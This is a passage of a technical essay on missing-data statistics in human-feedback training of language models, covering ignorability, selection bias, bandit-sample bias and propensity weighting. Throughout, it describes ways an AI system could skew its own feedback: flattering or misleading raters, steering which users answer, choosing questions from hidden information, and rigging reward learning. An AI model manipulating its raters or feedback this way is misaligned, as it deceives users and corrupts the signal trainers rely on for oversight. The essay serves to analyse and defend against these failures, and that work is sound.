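# Missing-data problems in human feedback that an AI system can influence

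## Preference feedback and the conditions for ignoring missing data

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. A company that runs a chatbot has judgements on only a small share of its conversations, from people it asked or who chose to give feedback, and it must infer what people would think of the rest. Statisticians have studied this kind of inference since the 1970s, mostly for surveys, where respondents skip questions, and medical studies, where patients drop out.

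Unlike a questionnaire, an AI system in training changes in response to the answers people give, and it can also influence those answers. It may choose which two responses a person compares, write in a way that leads pleased readers to click and annoyed ones to leave, or flatter or mislead the person whose judgment becomes training data. The feedback channel is everything between a system's output and the label that enters training: the question, the person's decision to answer, and the answer. A system can affect each part of this channel, whether or not it has anything that could be called an intention.

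The process that determines which labels are recorded is ignorable when a trainer can leave it out of the analysis without changing what they infer about people's preferences. The conditions for this are long established and fairly exact.

### From ratings to a policy

In the usual set-up a person sees a prompt and two candidate answers, a and b, and picks one. The trainer fits a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an output, by giving each answer a numerical score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, links scores to choices. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, every item has a positive strength, and a judge picks a over b with probability equal to a's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e to the power r gives

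P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scored response has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 2 it has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the data can only show differences between scores.

The trainer picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to each recorded choice. In practice the trainer minimises the negative logarithm of this product, which is a sum of terms −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 70 pick answer a. The log-likelihood of a score gap d is 70 log σ(d) + 30 log σ(−d), and it peaks where σ(d) = 0.7, at d = log(70/30), or about 0.85. A real reward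 model is a neural network that scores texts it has never seen, but each comparison enters its training in the same way.

Thumbs and emoji need a different model because the person reacts to one answer rather than a pair. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages receive one. They coded a message as 1 if it had a heart and 0 otherwise, built a training set of one million examples in which the share of hearts was raised to 10%, and trained a classifier to predict the probability of a heart. They then trained language models on this prediction alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the model with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline.

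A zero in that dataset can mean that the reader disliked the answer, or that the reader liked it but left no heart. If only pleased readers leave hearts, the probability of a heart is the share of readers who are pleased times the share of pleased readers who click. Doubling either share therefore has the same effect on an answer's score. Han and colleagues present hearts as a practical proxy for satisfaction and do not equate the two. They have some evidence for the proxy, since new users who gave hearts more often were also more likely to stay. But the coding records non-response as a zero, which hides the fact that data are missing.

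The reward model next stands in for the people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the step plainly: the language model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely and the lower-rated ones less so. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users were one such signal in an update of April 2025. The model under training is the policy, the rule by which the system chooses its outputs. The standard objective is the average predicted reward minus a penalty, τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's outputs have moved from those of a reference model. The penalty, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, keeps the policy from drifting too far. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*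 (2024) gives the exact solution:

new probability of a ∝ reference probability of a × exp(r(a) / τ).

The odds of a against b therefore grow by a factor of exp(d/τ). With τ = 0.1, the 70% preference from the example multiplies the odds by about 4,800. A recorded share of 80% would multiply them by about a million. Actual training only approaches this optimum, but the formula shows why a ten-point error in the labels can become a large error in behaviour.

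Preference training can be offline, using a fixed set of comparisons, or online, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as collecting further preference data adaptively. Online training gives a system more opportunities to influence its feedback, because the policy trained on one round of labels generates the answers that people judge in the next.

### Recorded labels and target judgements

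Let q be a question, meaning a prompt and the answer or answers shown with it. The recorded label, Y, is the rating or choice that reaches the training data, with Y = 1 if it favours answer a. The response indicator, R, is 1 if a label was recorded for the item and 0 if not. When R = 0, Y is the label the person would have left. The target judgement, Y*, is the judgement the trainer wants to learn from, which is the one a person would give if adequately informed and not manipulated.

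What the trainer wants to estimate is P(Y* = 1 | q), the share of people whose target judgement would favour a, for every question that the policy may meet. What the log supplies is P(Y = 1 | q, R = 1), the share of favourable labels among those on record. The difference splits into two parts:

P(Y = 1 | q, R = 1) − P(Y* = 1 | q) = [P(Y = 1 | q, R = 1) − P(Y = 1 | q)] + [P(Y = 1 | q) − P(Y* = 1 | q)].

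The first bracket is the effect of selection. The second is the gap between what people say and what they would say if well informed, and label distortion is the part of that gap caused by the system's behaviour. Suppose half of all users would approve of a certain medical answer if they were properly informed. The answer's confident tone raises actual approval to 60%, and users who approve are more likely to leave a rating, so 75% of recorded ratings are thumbs up. Selection then accounts for 15 percentage points of the error and distortion for 10, and collecting more feedback of the same kind reduces neither.

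No dataset contains Y*, and what counts as "adequately informed" is open to dispute. Ordinary practice relies on a similar assumption, usually without stating it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the common abstraction as a stable probability that people prefer one response to another under an idealised process, with disagreement among raters treated as noise around it. If that is right, averaging many labels recovers the target. According to the same paper, the available datasets usually contain prompts, responses, a label and often a timestamp. Detailed records of how tasks reached raters are often missing, which is a problem because the next conditions depend on exactly what the log contains.

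### Three kinds of missing label

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, founded the modern theory, and its vocabulary survives, confusing names included.

Labels are missing completely at random when the probability of being missing is the same for all cases (*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*). This happens when a company randomly selects 5% of its conversations and pays raters to label every one selected. The recorded labels are then a random sample of the full set.

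Labels are missing at random when their absence depends only on recorded data, not on the missing label itself. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) gives the example of a labelling budget spent more on some items than others according to their observed features. Suppose a chatbot has produced 1,000 answers about code and 1,000 about personal matters, and people would approve of 60% of the code answers and 80% of the personal ones. The company sends half of the code answers to raters but only a tenth of the personal ones, and gets back about 300 approvals out of 500 and 80 out of 100. The pooled approval rate is 63%, but the true rate is 70%. The rates within each topic are still right, so a trainer who logged the topic can recover the 70% by weighting the two topics equally. Labels can therefore be missing at random even when the sampling is very uneven. The trainer's analysis can leave out the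 reason for the uneven sampling, but it has to include the topic.

Labels are missing not at random when, even after accounting for the recorded data, whether a label is missing depends on its value. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer and half of them are pleased. If 10% of the pleased readers click thumbs-up and 2% of the displeased readers click thumbs-down, the log will contain 50 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down. That is an approval rate of 83%, although only half the readers were pleased, and nothing else in the log would reveal the error.

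### Why the missingness term drops out

Rubin's result, which has a short proof, gives the conditions under which a trainer can ignore the selection in the second of these situations.

Write u for the labels on record, v for the missing ones, and r for the pattern of recorded and missing items. Let θ be the parameters that describe preferences (in a Bradley–Terry model, the scores) and φ the parameters that describe how labels go missing. The joint probability of labels and pattern is

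f(u, v | θ) × g(r | u, v, φ).

Here f is the preference model, g is the missingness model, and both take the questions as given. The trainer knows u and r but not v, so the likelihood has to sum over every value that v could have had:

L(θ, φ) = Σᵥ f(u, v | θ) × g(r | u, v, φ).

Now suppose the labels are missing at random. Then g has the same value for every possible v, and it can move outside the sum:

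L(θ, φ) = g(r | u, φ) × Σᵥ f(u, v | θ) = g(r | u, φ) × f(u | θ).

One factor, g, contains only φ, and the other, f(u | θ), contains only θ. If the two sets of parameters are also distinct, so that any value of θ can go with any value of φ, then g doesn't affect which θ fits best, and the trainer can maximise f(u | θ) alone. In the sum for Bradley–Terry comparisons, a missing comparison contributes σ(d) + σ(−d), which is 1, and so drops out, leaving the ordinary training loss on the recorded comparisons. *Asymptotics of Nonparametric Estimation under general non-monotone MAR missingness* (2026) restates the result along with its Bayesian form, which assumes independent priors for θ and φ.

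The requirement of distinct parameters is the milder of the two conditions. It fails if people are more likely to respond when the gap in score between two answers is wider, because response rates then carry information about the scores, which a trainer who ignores those rates loses. Galati (2019), in *A fresh look at igorability for likelihood inference*, suggests treating the condition as the analyst's choice of whether to impose a link between θ and φ. If the analyst imposes no link and the real process is missing at random, the analyst doesn't need to write down a missingness model.

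When labels are missing not at random, g stays inside the sum. In the example with 1,000 readers, let θ be the share who are pleased. The naive likelihood, θ⁵⁰(1 − θ)¹⁰, peaks at 83%. Someone who knew the two response rates would multiply it by a term for the 940 silent readers, (0.98 − 0.08θ)⁹⁴⁰, which would move the peak to exactly 50%. But the clicks alone don't reveal those rates. If 83% of readers were pleased and everyone clicked at a rate of 6%, the expected log would again be 50 thumbs up and 10 down, so no number of clicks can distinguish the two explanations. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, remind users of these methods that a tractable analysis comes "only at the cost of untestable assumptions".

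Seaman and colleagues wrote mainly to clear up a different confusion, between two versions of missing at random. Rubin's definition requires that, given the labels actually recorded, the probability of the missingness pattern that actually occurred does not depend on the missing values. Seaman and colleagues call this realised missing at random, and it suffices for comparing values of θ by their likelihood on this dataset. Claims about repeated sampling, such as how far an estimate would be off on average or how often a 95% interval would contain the truth, also involve datasets that might have arisen but did not. For these claims, the sufficient condition for likelihood methods is everywhere missing at random, which requires the same independence for every possible pattern and every possible set of labels.

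The difference is easiest to see when nothing is missing. Suppose 20 people read an answer and all 20 happen to click. With no missing label for the pattern to depend on, the data are missing at random in the realised sense. Pleased people may still click more readily than others, so next week's log may overrepresent them. Seaman and colleagues recount a published disagreement between two statisticians about a case like this, where each was right under his own definition.

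Mealli and Rubin (2015), in *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions*, named the stronger condition "missing always at random" and pointed out that neither condition is in general a statement about conditional independence, though people often paraphrase them that way. Under the stronger condition, standard errors should come from the observed information, which is the curvature of the likelihood at the actual data. The textbook alternative, the naive expected information, requires labels to be missing completely at random. Rubin had already given a stricter rule for sampling-distribution inferences in general, which also requires the recorded data to be "observed at random". So even when likelihood inference can ignore why labels are missing, other statistics a trainer might compute can be biased, such as plain averages when earlier answers decide which questions come next.

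*Missing at random, likelihood ignorability and model completeness* (Lu and Copas, 2004) shows that for a sufficiently rich family of preference models ("complete", in the technical sense), ignoring the missing-data mechanism is valid for frequentist likelihood inference if and only if the mechanism is missing at random. There are exceptions outside such families. *Missing Data Assumptions* (Little, 2021) gives an example where the mechanism is ignorable although the labels are not missing at random. A trainer would need a specific reason to expect such an exception.

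No refinement of the conditions can guarantee that the model fits or that the labels mean what the trainer takes them to mean. Rubin wrote that the conditions lead to "correct inferences", and Galati notes that this means inferences from the correct likelihood for the chosen model. If every user answers every question but the system has misled them all, no label is missing and the conditions hold trivially, yet the trainer precisely estimates the wrong preferences.

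### The causal version of the conditions

Causal inference approaches the same territory by asking what a person would have said to a question that somebody else received. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the prompt and the two responses as a treatment and the label as its outcome. Each person has a potential label L(q) for every question q, including all the ones they never see. With Q for the question that a person actually received, the assumptions are these:

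- Consistency: the label on record is the potential label for the question received, L(Q).
- Unconfoundedness: for every q, the potential label L(q) is independent of which question the person received.
- Positivity: every question has a probability strictly between 0 and 1 of being the one received.

Together, consistency, unconfoundedness and positivity imply that the average of L(q) over everyone equals the average label among the people who received q. Consistency lets the trainer treat their labels as values of L(q), unconfoundedness makes those people representative of everyone, and positivity guarantees that some people received q. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the observed choices then determine the difference in reward between two responses but, as before, not the absolute level of reward.

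Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that unconfoundedness easily fails when users write their own prompts. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them. Suppose, for illustration, that experts are 20% of the population, and that 80% of experts and 30% of other people prefer the technical answer to a plain one. Then 40% of the population prefers the technical answer. But if experts write 80% of the niche prompts, 70% of the labels on those prompts favor it. Conditioning on expertise fixes this if the log records expertise. If it doesn't, the data remain confounded and the trainer cannot tell.

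This is the missing-at-random condition in another form. Potential labels for questions that a person never received are missing labels, and their absence must again be unrelated to their values, given what the trainer has recorded. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) uses the missing-data form directly, giving each pair of models an indicator for whether anyone compared them on a given prompt and a selection probability, or propensity. With positivity and labels missing at random, the preference rate among the recorded comparisons equals the rate among all comparisons.

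Positivity is unrealistic for individual texts, since almost every possible text has a negligible chance of appearing in a dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead require that every combination of the features that matter, such as topic, tone and length, can occur. Reward models rely on a similar requirement whenever they score a new answer. The Bradley–Terry formula goes further by predicting the results of comparisons nobody has made, which is fine if the formula is true. Frauen and colleagues point out that preferences can run in cycles, and that the formula is then misleading. Suppose 70% of people prefer a to b, 70% prefer b to c, and 70% prefer c to a. A trainer who collects only the first two comparisons will fit them perfectly and conclude that 84% of people prefer a to c, when only 30% do. The labels are missing at random, because no person's answer influenced which comparisons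 took place. But the comparison between a and c had no chance of occurring, so the trainer's estimate for it depends on an untested formula.

Consistency deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because the form above only ties the recorded label to what the person would say on seeing that question, whether or not they are well informed. If one response contains a persuasive falsehood, the approval it wins is a consistent L(q) but not the target judgement. To learn P(Y* = 1 | q), the trainer needs the stronger assumption that the labels people give agree, at least on average, with those they would give if adequately informed and not manipulated. Deceptive or manipulative outputs undermine this assumption, and randomising the questions does not prevent that.

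### Where a system can enter

A system can influence which questions people are asked, how they answer, and whether they answer, and the damage depends on which of these it affects. If it chooses questions using only what is in the trainer's log, the labels remain missing at random, however lopsided the choice. This no longer holds if the system also uses information that is not in the log, such as a hint in a conversation about how a user will answer. Leaving a comparison out altogether is harmful in either case because, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) observes, people cannot select viewpoints that are never among the candidates. One behaviour can also have two of these effects at once. Flattery, for example, may win undeserved approval and, by pleasing people, make those who approve more likely to click.

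| Point of influence | Example | Condition under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | A system never sets one kind of answer against its strongest rival | Positivity; also unconfoundedness, if the choice draws on information outside the log |
| Affecting whether a person answers | A warm closing line prompts pleased readers to click, while annoyed readers leave | Missing at random; also positivity, if some people never answer |
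| Changing the answer | A confident false explanation wins a thumbs-up | Agreement between Y and Y*, the stronger form of consistency |

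## When a system chooses its questions from the logged record

Human judgements are expensive, so it makes sense to use them on questions they can help settle. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that favours the pairs for which one more vote should narrow the confidence interval most. In simulations in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 10,000 votes certified the best of ten models in 38% of runs when pairs were chosen at random, and in 52% when a rule chose pairs for that purpose.

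When a system uses a rule to choose its questions from the logged record, earlier votes affect which votes it collects next, so the system shapes its own data. The selection is still ignorable as long as the rule uses only what is in the log.

### Why the choice of question cancels

Take a learner with two options, say a brief and a detailed style of answer. In each round it shows one reader an answer in one style, and the reader clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. (Assume for now that everyone clicks.) Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the shares of readers who approve of each option, Aₜ the option shown in round t, and Yₜ the label. Let Hₜ₋₁ be the log before round t, with every earlier option, label and random number. The rule shows option a with probability πₜ(a | Hₜ₋₁), which can depend on the log in any way at all. The probability of everything that happened is then

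∏ₜ πₜ(Aₜ | Hₜ₋₁) × ∏ₜ P(Yₜ | Aₜ).

If option 1 appeared n₁ times and won s₁ thumbs-up, and likewise for option 2, the second product equals

μ₁^s₁ (1 − μ₁)^(n₁−s₁) × μ₂^s₂ (1 − μ₂)^(n₂−s₂).

The first product adds no information about μ₁ and μ₂. The choices depend on past labels, which depend on approval, but the log already contains those labels. Given the labels, each π is a constant that multiplies the likelihood by the same amount whatever the values of μ₁ and μ₂.

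Suppose option 1 gets a thumbs-up, option 2 gets a thumbs-down, and the learner returns to option 1, which now gets a thumbs-down. If the rule always picks the current leader, the likelihood is μ₁(1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂). If it picks the leader 95% of the time, the likelihood is 0.95 times that expression. A schedule fixed in advance gives the same likelihood as the first rule. All three likelihoods peak at μ₁ = 0.5 and μ₂ = 0, and a Bayesian with a given prior reaches the same posterior in each case. *Bayesian Inference for Sequential Treatments under Latent Sequential Ignorability* (2016) makes this point about two treatments given in sequence. Under the right condition, the analyst need not model how the second was assigned.

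The condition is sequential ignorability. Suppose Yₜ(a) is the label that the reader in round t would give to option a, and Xₜ is the prompt. The choice of question is sequentially ignorable if, given Hₜ₋₁ and Xₜ, the option shown is independent of all the labels Yₜ(a) that this reader might give. This is the unconfoundedness condition from the previous section, applied in each round. The past must be held fixed because, as *Inverse-Probability-Weighted Kernel Estimation of Regression Derivatives Under Missing-at-Random Responses* points out, a condition that mentions only the current question is too weak when observations depend on one another.

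A rule for choosing questions can use random numbers without harm as long as they are independent of what readers would say. Sargent and colleagues remark that the condition holds when a platform assigns a pair before it observes the vote. In their set-up, the rule uses only the prompt and the history, and this matters more than the timing. A rule that also used an unlogged user profile could violate the condition even if it assigned the pair before anyone voted.

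Farewell, Huang and Didelez (2017), in *Ignorability for general longitudinal data*, prove a general version of the factorisation for measurements taken over time. In their example, an antenatal clinic uses earlier ultrasound measurements to decide when to scan a fetus again. The scan dates then drop out of the likelihood for growth, even though slow-growing fetuses get more scans. This no longer holds if the mother's health is unrecorded and affects both the baby's growth and her requests for extra scans.

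### Why the averages are still too low

This seems to contradict a theorem in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018), which proves that in data of this kind the sample mean for every option is too low on average, given two conditions. The first, Exploit, compares two histories that have the same number of labels and differ only in the labels for option k. If the rule picks k in the history where k's average is lower, it must also pick k in the one where k's average is higher. The second, independence of irrelevant options, requires that when the rule doesn't pick k, the labels for k don't affect which other option it picks. With two options, Exploit is enough. Common rules satisfy both conditions. The bias is zero only if the number of labels for an option doesn't depend on what those labels were.

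Their smallest example has three rounds. The learner shows each option once, then shows whichever did better, or option 1 if they tied. Suppose half of all readers approve of each option, so the four possible pairs of first labels are equally likely.

| First labels (option 1, option 2) | Shown in round 3 | Labels for option 1 | Expected average for option 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, up | Option 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
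| Up, down | Option 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Down, up | Option 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Down, down | Option 1 | 2 | 0.25 |

The mean of the last column is 0.4375, which is 0.0625 below the truth. The damage comes from the third row. If option 1 always got a second label, its average would be unbiased. It misses out when its first label is a thumbs-down and option 2's is a thumbs-up, which has probability (1 − μ₁)μ₂. The average is then stuck at 0, when a second label would have raised it by μ₁/2 in expectation. The bias is therefore

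−½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂.

Option 2's average is biased downward too, because option 2 gets an extra label only after a good start, and that label tends to pull a lucky average back down. The bias is −½ μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁), which is also −0.0625 here.

If 1,000 teams each run this experiment, together they should collect about 1,750 labels for option 1, about 875 of them thumbs-up. Pooling the labels gives the right answer, 50%. The combined likelihood also peaks at 50%, because multiplying the teams' likelihoods adds up their counts. Averaging the teams' 1,000 separate averages gives 43.75%, because a team with one label gets as much weight as a team with two, and every team with one label got a thumbs-down. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, prove that in general the bias of an option's average equals minus the covariance between the average and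 the number of labels, divided by the expected number of labels.

The two results are compatible because, as Seaman and colleagues explain, repeated sampling is different from the likelihood of a single dataset. The theorem averages over all the logs that might have arisen, while the likelihood compares values of μ₁ on the one that did. A trainer still has reason for caution, because a fitted score is a point estimate. In this example it is the sample mean, which is biased, and ignorability doesn't make the peak of the likelihood right on average.

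The bias can also be upward. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, show that its sign depends on how the data collection starts, continues and ends. Suppose a team shows an answer to one reader, stops if it gets a thumbs-up, and otherwise tries one more reader. If the true approval rate is 50%, the measured rate will average 62.5%. A team that stops collecting votes as soon as its new model looks good will overrate the model in the same way.

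### How large the bias is

A three-round example exaggerates the problem. Wang and colleagues calculate its size for longer runs of UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm (a rule that divides its trials between learning about options and using the best one). In round t, UCB1 adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) to the average of each option, where n is the option's number of labels, and shows the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options with fewer labels, so UCB1 keeps returning to them.

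The bias in an option's average depends on how the option compares with the others. If one option is strictly the best, its average is almost unbiased in a long run. A worse option has a bias of about the square of its standard error, so having few labels causes much more error than choosing questions adaptively. The bias is a more serious problem when options tie for best, because chance fluctuations keep shifting questions between them. In that case the bias, measured in standard errors, shrinks only as 1/√(log T), where T is the number of rounds.

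Even this bias is usually tolerable for a trainer. For two options with 50% approval and 1,000 rounds, the leading term of the formula implies that UCB1 underestimates each option's approval by about 0.3 percentage points, while the standard error is about 2.2 points. In the earlier example where pleased readers clicked more readily than annoyed ones, the error was 33 points.

The bias affects one-sided tests more than two-sided ones. With three tied options and 1,000 rounds, Wang and colleagues calculate that a one-sided test of whether an option falls below some standard has a false-alarm rate of 6.8% instead of the nominal 5%. With ten times as many rounds, the rate is still about 6.6%. Two-sided tests are nearly unaffected because the errors in the two tails cancel. More exploration also reduces the bias, but it increases regret, the expected loss from not always showing the best option.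 Within this family of rules, halving the bias, measured in standard errors, roughly quadruples the regret.

A purely greedy learner can abandon the best option after a few unlucky labels, and in simulations by Nie and colleagues its bias levelled off instead of vanishing. Thompson sampling shows each option with probability equal to the current posterior probability that it is the best. According to *Statistical Inference under Adaptive Sampling with LinUCB* (2025), UCB makes the number of labels per option predictable enough for the usual normal approximation, but Thompson sampling does so only if the analyst inflates its posterior variance.

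Medical statisticians have argued about such rules since the 1930s. For their review *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020), Robertson, Lee and colleagues simulated trials of 200 patients comparing two treatments with success rates of 25% and 35%. Thompson sampling assigned over 20 more patients to the worse treatment than to the better one in about 14% of trials, compared with 7% for equal randomisation. The review also reports that estimates converge on the true values if the number of patients given each treatment grows without limit. For common types of outcome, standard tests work in large samples if each treatment's share of patients settles strictly between 0 and 1.

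### When the preference model is wrong

A more serious problem arises if the preference model is wrong. The choice rule still cancels out of the likelihood, but the location of the likelihood's peak then depends on which questions the system asked, and more data won't remove that dependence.

In the cycle from the previous section, 70% of people prefer a to b, 70% prefer b to c, and 70% prefer c to a. If the system asks about each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, which is a fair summary of a cycle. If instead 45% of its questions compare a with b, 45% compare b with c, and 10% compare a with c, the fit ranks a above b above c and predicts that 71% of people prefer a to c, when only 30% do. The system has in effect picked the ranking by choosing how often to ask about each pair, even though nobody's preferences have changed and it may have chosen every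 question from the log.

Inverse-propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each label's contribution by the propensity, the probability with which the system asked that question. With 1,000 questions in the example, the log holds 450, 450 and 100 labels for the three pairs, and the weights are 1/0.45, 1/0.45 and 1/0.10. Each pair then counts as 1,000 comparisons. In the pair with 100 labels, 70 people preferred c to a, and they now count as 700. The fitted scores are equal again.

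The method works because the propensity cancels in expectation. The estimate of option a's approval, μ, is the sum of Yₜ/πₜ(a) over the rounds that show a, divided by the total number of rounds. Each round shows a with probability πₜ(a), so it adds πₜ(a) × μ/πₜ(a) = μ to the sum on average, even if πₜ changes with the history. The estimate is therefore unbiased when the number of rounds is fixed, which also removes the bias that Nie and colleagues found. Chiang and colleagues used such weights for Chatbot Arena's win rates and Bradley–Terry scores, so the scores reflect a uniform mix of pairs whatever mix the voters saw.

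Sargent and colleagues measured the effect of weighting using real prompts and answers from ten models, with a reward model in place of voters. In 90% of rounds the system compared two of the five current leaders, and in the rest it compared a random pair. They checked how often nominal 90% confidence intervals contained the true difference in score between two models. For the pair with the lowest rate, it was 40% without weights and 88% with them. Under a version of Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule, which spreads questions almost evenly, the rate was 88% with or without weights.

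### What the weights cost

Weighting requires the true propensity of each question, which is the probability of asking it at the moment the system did. If that probability was 5% but is logged as 10%, the weighted estimate of approval will be half what it should be on average. The true propensity is hard to reconstruct later because it depends on the exact history and the version of the rule in use at that moment.

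Weighting also needs positivity, which means every label must have a nonzero chance of being collected. UCB1's choices still cancel from the likelihood, but the algorithm is deterministic, so given the history every propensity is 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues note that the standard weights don't apply to it.

Small propensities are allowed, but they make the estimate noisier. When the propensity π is constant, the variance of the weighted average over T rounds is (μ/π − μ²)/T, which grows without limit as π approaches zero. The figures below are for 10,000 rounds and a true approval μ of 50%.

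| Propensity | Expected labels | Weight per label | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 7.1 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 22.4 |

In the last row, each thumbs-up raises the estimate by ten points, so eleven of them would put approval at 110%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rounds keeps the estimate from exceeding 100%. This adds a little bias, and the estimate still rests on only ten labels.

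### What a trainer can enforce

No test on the recorded data can establish sequential ignorability, as Farewell and colleagues emphasize for their own version of the condition. But a trainer who controls the software that picks the questions can design it to satisfy the condition, whereas a survey statistician has to guess why people didn't reply.

The component that chooses questions should have access only to what the log stores: prompts, candidate answers, past labels, the random seed and the version of the rule. An auditor can then rerun the rule and check that it produces the same questions. The log also allows a re-randomisation test, which Robertson and colleagues describe for clinical trials. The analyst holds the labels fixed, regenerates the sequence of choices thousands of times, and counts how often a difference as large as the observed one would appear if the options were equal.

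The log should record when each label was given, and the analysis should account for it. Suppose approval of both options rises from 50% in one month to 70% in the next, while the system goes from showing option 1 in 10% of rounds to showing it in 90%. If both months have the same number of rounds, option 1 averages 68% approval over the two months and option 2 averages 52%, although readers never preferred one to the other.

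The system should also store the propensity of every question at the moment it asks, and keep that propensity above a floor. Sargent and colleagues give a simple formula. With K possible questions, a floor m, and any preferred rule ρ, the system asks question a with probability

m + (1 − Km) × ρ(a).

Ten models make 45 pairs, so a floor of 0.2% per pair assigns 9% of the questions at random, leaves 91% to the preferred rule, and caps every weight at 500. The floor has to be permanent. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the probability of asking about a pair falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimator of its win rate can converge at the usual rate of one over the square root of the number of rounds, even with help from an AI judge. A good judge does allow a lower floor. In their simulations with four models, a judge that knew the true preference probabilities cut the cost of evaluation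 by 53% at about the same precision, while an uninformative judge barely reduced it.

A minimum probability of selection applies only to questions on the candidate list. If a round of training stops the policy from writing a certain kind of answer, questions about that kind of answer drop off the list, and choosing at random among the remaining questions will not bring them back.

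## When a system chooses its questions using information the trainer lacks

The choice of questions stops being ignorable when it depends on something missing from the trainer's log that is related to how people will answer. This hidden selection makes the labels missing not at random, and careful analysis of the log will not fix that.

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users. Half are newcomers, 80% of whom prefer an agreeable answer to a blunt one. The other half are regulars, 30% of whom prefer the agreeable answer, so the share among all users is 55%. The system asks 1,000 users to compare the two answers. It can tell newcomers from regulars by the way they write, but the log stores only the answers and the votes. If 900 of the 1,000 are newcomers, the agreeable answer gets 720 votes from newcomers and 30 from regulars, or 75% of the total. If 900 are regulars, it gets 35%.

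Training magnifies the difference. With τ = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by about 7 if the share is 55% and by about 59,000 if the share is 75%. If the share is 35%, the policy divides the odds by about 490.

When a rule uses only the log, its propensities are constants that cancel from the likelihood. Here they don't. In the 75% case the system asks 18% of newcomers and 2% of regulars. The trainer can't see who is who, so the likelihood has to add up both possibilities:

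P(asked, and prefers the agreeable answer) = ½ × 0.18 × 0.80 + ½ × 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.075.

Each propensity multiplies a different approval rate, so we cannot factor either one out of the sum. Dividing the sum by the overall 10% chance that the system asks a question gives 75%.

The trainer can correct the estimate by weighting if the log records group membership. The trainer finds 80% approval among newcomers and 30% among regulars, gives the groups equal weight, and gets 55%. Weighting by a stored propensity also works, but only if it is the one the system used, 18% or 2%, which reveals the group. If the log holds only the overall rate of 10%, every vote gets the same weight and the estimate stays at 75%. As in the earlier example of thumbs-up clicks, the trainer can't detect the mistake from the votes alone.

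A system can do this without planning to. If training rewards it for getting replies, and newcomers reply more often, it will end up asking newcomers. But *Exploiting the Data Gap* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2024) showed that deliberate omissions can also mislead standard missing-data methods.

### A child choosing which parent to ask

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analysed an agent that learns its reward function, the rule that scores outcomes, while acting to score well on whichever function it ends up with. The agent therefore has a stake in the answers it collects. In their running example, a child torn between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor asks one parent which to choose, then permanently adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal, worth 10 points compared with 1 for medicine.

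A learning process, in this framework, assigns a probability to each reward function given the full history of the agent's actions and observations. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on the environment, so that the history matters purely as evidence about which environment the agent is in:

P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | environment) × P(environment | history),

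where the sum runs over the possible environments. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point in the history, the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows from there. (Reward functions can be averaged, so "half banker, half doctor" is itself a reward function.) Otherwise the process is *riggable*.

The child's rule is always to believe the parent it asks. Which of these properties the rule has depends on the child's prior, meaning its beliefs about the parents before it asks.

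| Child's prior | Chance of "banker" if it asks the mother | Chance of "banker" if it asks the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

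If the parents agree, the answer exists before the child asks, and asking either parent reveals it. If they disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the career, but when all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the child can't predict which career that choice will lead to.

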